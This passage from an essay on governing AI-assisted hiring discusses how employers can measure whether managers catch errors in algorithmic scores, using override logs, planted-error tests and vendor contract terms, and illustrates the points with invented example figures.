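*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls oversight "an organisational design problem before it is an interface one". It says that reviewing every case is the strongest form of control but turns into rubber-stamping when there are too many cases. Lawmakers have not followed Green's advice. Spatola (2026) writes in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* that keeping a person in the process is becoming the default safeguard in American government.

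In Cecil and colleagues' experiment with a 60-second limit, participants corrected many of the advice's mistakes without increasing the total number of correct decisions. The advice was wrong for about 4 of the 16 résumés, and participants still judged 61 per cent of these correctly, or about 2.4 each. But they also got 22 per cent of the other 12 wrong, or about 2.6 each.

Green wrote about governments, and private employers don't need the public's approval for their software. Where a works council exists, it could partly fill the public's role. Green's demand for evidence applies to any employer, because a company that relies on managers to catch errors should know how many they catch.

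### What an override log can show

Suppose an employer checks 500 past scores and finds that 50 were wrong. It also finds from its log that managers overrode six scores. Even if all six overrides corrected a wrong score, managers caught only 6 of the 50 errors, or 12 per cent. If two of the six replaced a right score with a wrong decision, managers caught 8 per cent.

The override rate here is 1.2 per cent, but that alone would prove nothing. The table compares this employer (A) with two others that also have 500 yes-or-no scores. All the figures are invented.

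| | Wrong scores | Overrides | Errors caught | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 | 6 | At most 6 (12%) | At least 44 |
| Employer B | 5 | 6 | 5 (100%) | 1 |
| Employer C | 50 | 60 | 10 (20%) | 90 |

A's and B's managers overrode scores at the same rate, but B's managers caught every error. C's managers overrode scores ten times as often, correcting 10 wrong scores but replacing 50 correct ones with wrong decisions. They would have made fewer wrong decisions by accepting every score.

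How often people disagree with a system doesn't by itself show how well they review its scores. Officials in Catalonia use a system called RisCanvi to assess whether prisoners will reoffend. According to figures that Agudo and colleagues cite, officials disagree with it only 3.2 per cent of the time, although only 18 per cent of those it classifies as high-risk go on to reoffend. The officials may be obeying it blindly, but these figures don't prove it. The 3.2 per cent also covers prisoners the system considered low-risk, and a person can be a risk without reoffending.

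The log also doesn't show whether a manager studied a file and agreed with the score or clicked "accept" without opening it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends recording reasons for agreement as well as disagreement, and auditing a sample of the agreements. Asking for both reasons also removes the extra disadvantage of an override when managers weigh their risk of blame. Employer A accepted 494 scores, and at least 44 of them were wrong. An auditor who rechecked a random 100 of those acceptances would expect to find about nine errors, enough to see that the problem is serious without rechecking all 494.

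The paper recommends these measures but does not test them. An audit also has to define what counts as a wrong score. An expired licence or miscounted parental leave is a clear mistake, but a prediction about someone the employer never hired cannot be checked against a known outcome.

### Planting errors to test the reviewers

An employer can test whether managers notice errors by taking files whose correct assessment it has already established, changing some of the scores or facts, and mixing the files into the managers' normal work. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes this kind of procedure for scientific work. The tester independently establishes the right answer, keeps a verified copy and introduces one known error, then runs the same test once under neutral conditions and once with an explicit instruction to look for errors.

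Comparing the two conditions would be especially useful in HR. If managers catch 5 of 20 planted errors in normal work and 15 of 20 when they know there are errors to find, they can spot errors but don't usually look. More time or fewer files might help. If they catch 5 in both cases, they probably need training or better information. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* also recommends training on known errors.

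Twenty errors are too few for a precise answer. A result of 5 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate between about 9 and 49 per cent. With 25 out of 100, the range narrows to 17 to 35 per cent.

The test also needs unaltered files, to show how often managers reject correct scores, and files without any score, to show how often they make mistakes on their own. In Cecil and colleagues' experiment with a 60-second limit, participants who received wrong advice decided wrongly 39 per cent of the time, but those without advice were wrong 29 per cent of the time. Many of the mistakes in the group that received wrong advice would therefore have happened without it.

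Planted errors must be ones a manager could notice. Nobody at Martin's company could see his missing years in the layoff example, so a similar error would test the vendor's software rather than the manager. The employer should use invented people or past cases, so that nobody loses a job because of a missed error.

There seems to be no published test of this kind in an HR department, but *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of software tasks, suggests what one might find. It followed 71 cases in which an AI's work contained a hidden defect. To succeed, participants had to notice the defect, correct it and check the correction. Some failed even after seeing evidence of the defect. Participants checked better in a second round, so training might help, although practice with the task could also explain the improvement. In HR, the employer could record whether the manager opened the file, noticed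 the problem and changed the decision. A manager who notices an error but doesn't change the decision may fear the consequences, and another explanation on the screen won't remove that fear.

### What to ask for in the contract

Many of these checks depend on information that the vendor holds, so the employer should arrange access to it before buying. No study seems to have compared employers with different contracts, so the terms below are recommendations based on the failures described earlier.

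| Term | What the employer should get | A failure it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Validation data | Results for recent applicants to similar jobs, overall and by group, and the accuracy of a simpler model | The data in the Workday case did not include age |
| Notice of updates | Time to test a new version before managers see its scores | An update lost Martin's best years |
| Audit access | Permission for an independent expert to examine the model, and correction of individual errors | Houston could not verify its teachers' scores or correct just one |
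| Control of thresholds | The current value and the right to change it | The third résumé missed the cutoff by 0.01 |

When the model is updated, the employer could run 200 old applications through the old and new versions. If 12 of them cross the threshold in either direction, a manager can read those 12 in 48 minutes and judge whether the changes make sense, instead of rereading all 200.

Audit access should extend to the vendor's suppliers where possible. *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* describes hiring tools that use language models to extract facts from résumés and match candidates with jobs, and bias can spread through these models. The vendor may not have the right to open a supplier's model to an auditor, but it could still promise to forward notices of the supplier's updates and let the employer test the finished tool with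 altered résumés.

The right to change a threshold needs limits too. A manager who can change it after seeing the names could lower it just far enough to let in a friend. The HR department should set one threshold for each vacancy before the scores arrive and record any later change and the reason for it. If the threshold changes, everyone who now passes should be considered, not only the applicant who prompted the change.

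Small employers may have to accept the vendor's standard terms, and can only ask the same questions and buy elsewhere if the answers are poor. Large employers can negotiate, but they then have to use the rights they obtain.
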